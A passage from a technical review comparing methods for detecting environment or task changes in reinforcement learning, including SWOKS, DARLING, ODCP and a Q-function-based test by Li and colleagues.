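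In large continuous state spaces, reward detectors have an advantage because a reward is one number however many coordinates the state has. The other detectors need some form of compression. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, a version of DARLING probes one set of independent feature directions per step instead of every state. Lee and Shim divided each of CartPole's four coordinates into ten bins, which already gives 10,000 symbols.

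*Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents SWOKS, a detector for agents with deep networks. SWOKS is closer to the methods that compare visited states. It summarises changes in transitions or rewards with sliced Wasserstein distance, and decides whether the task has changed with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two one-dimensional samples. It can also recognise a task that returns. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats identifying tasks and detecting changes in the environment as separate problems, and an operator looking for a fault mainly needs to detect changes.

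The simulations by Li and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They test their Q-function method against several others, including ODCP, which applies a likelihood-ratio test to the joint distribution of states and rewards. ODCP is therefore close to a comparison of visited states with rewards added. In most cases the agent earned more with the Q-function test than with ODCP, and it generally earned more than with MBCD too. But the agent updated its policy after every 15 time points, and Li and colleagues point out that ODCP may react to a change of policy, so the setup put ODCP at a disadvantage.
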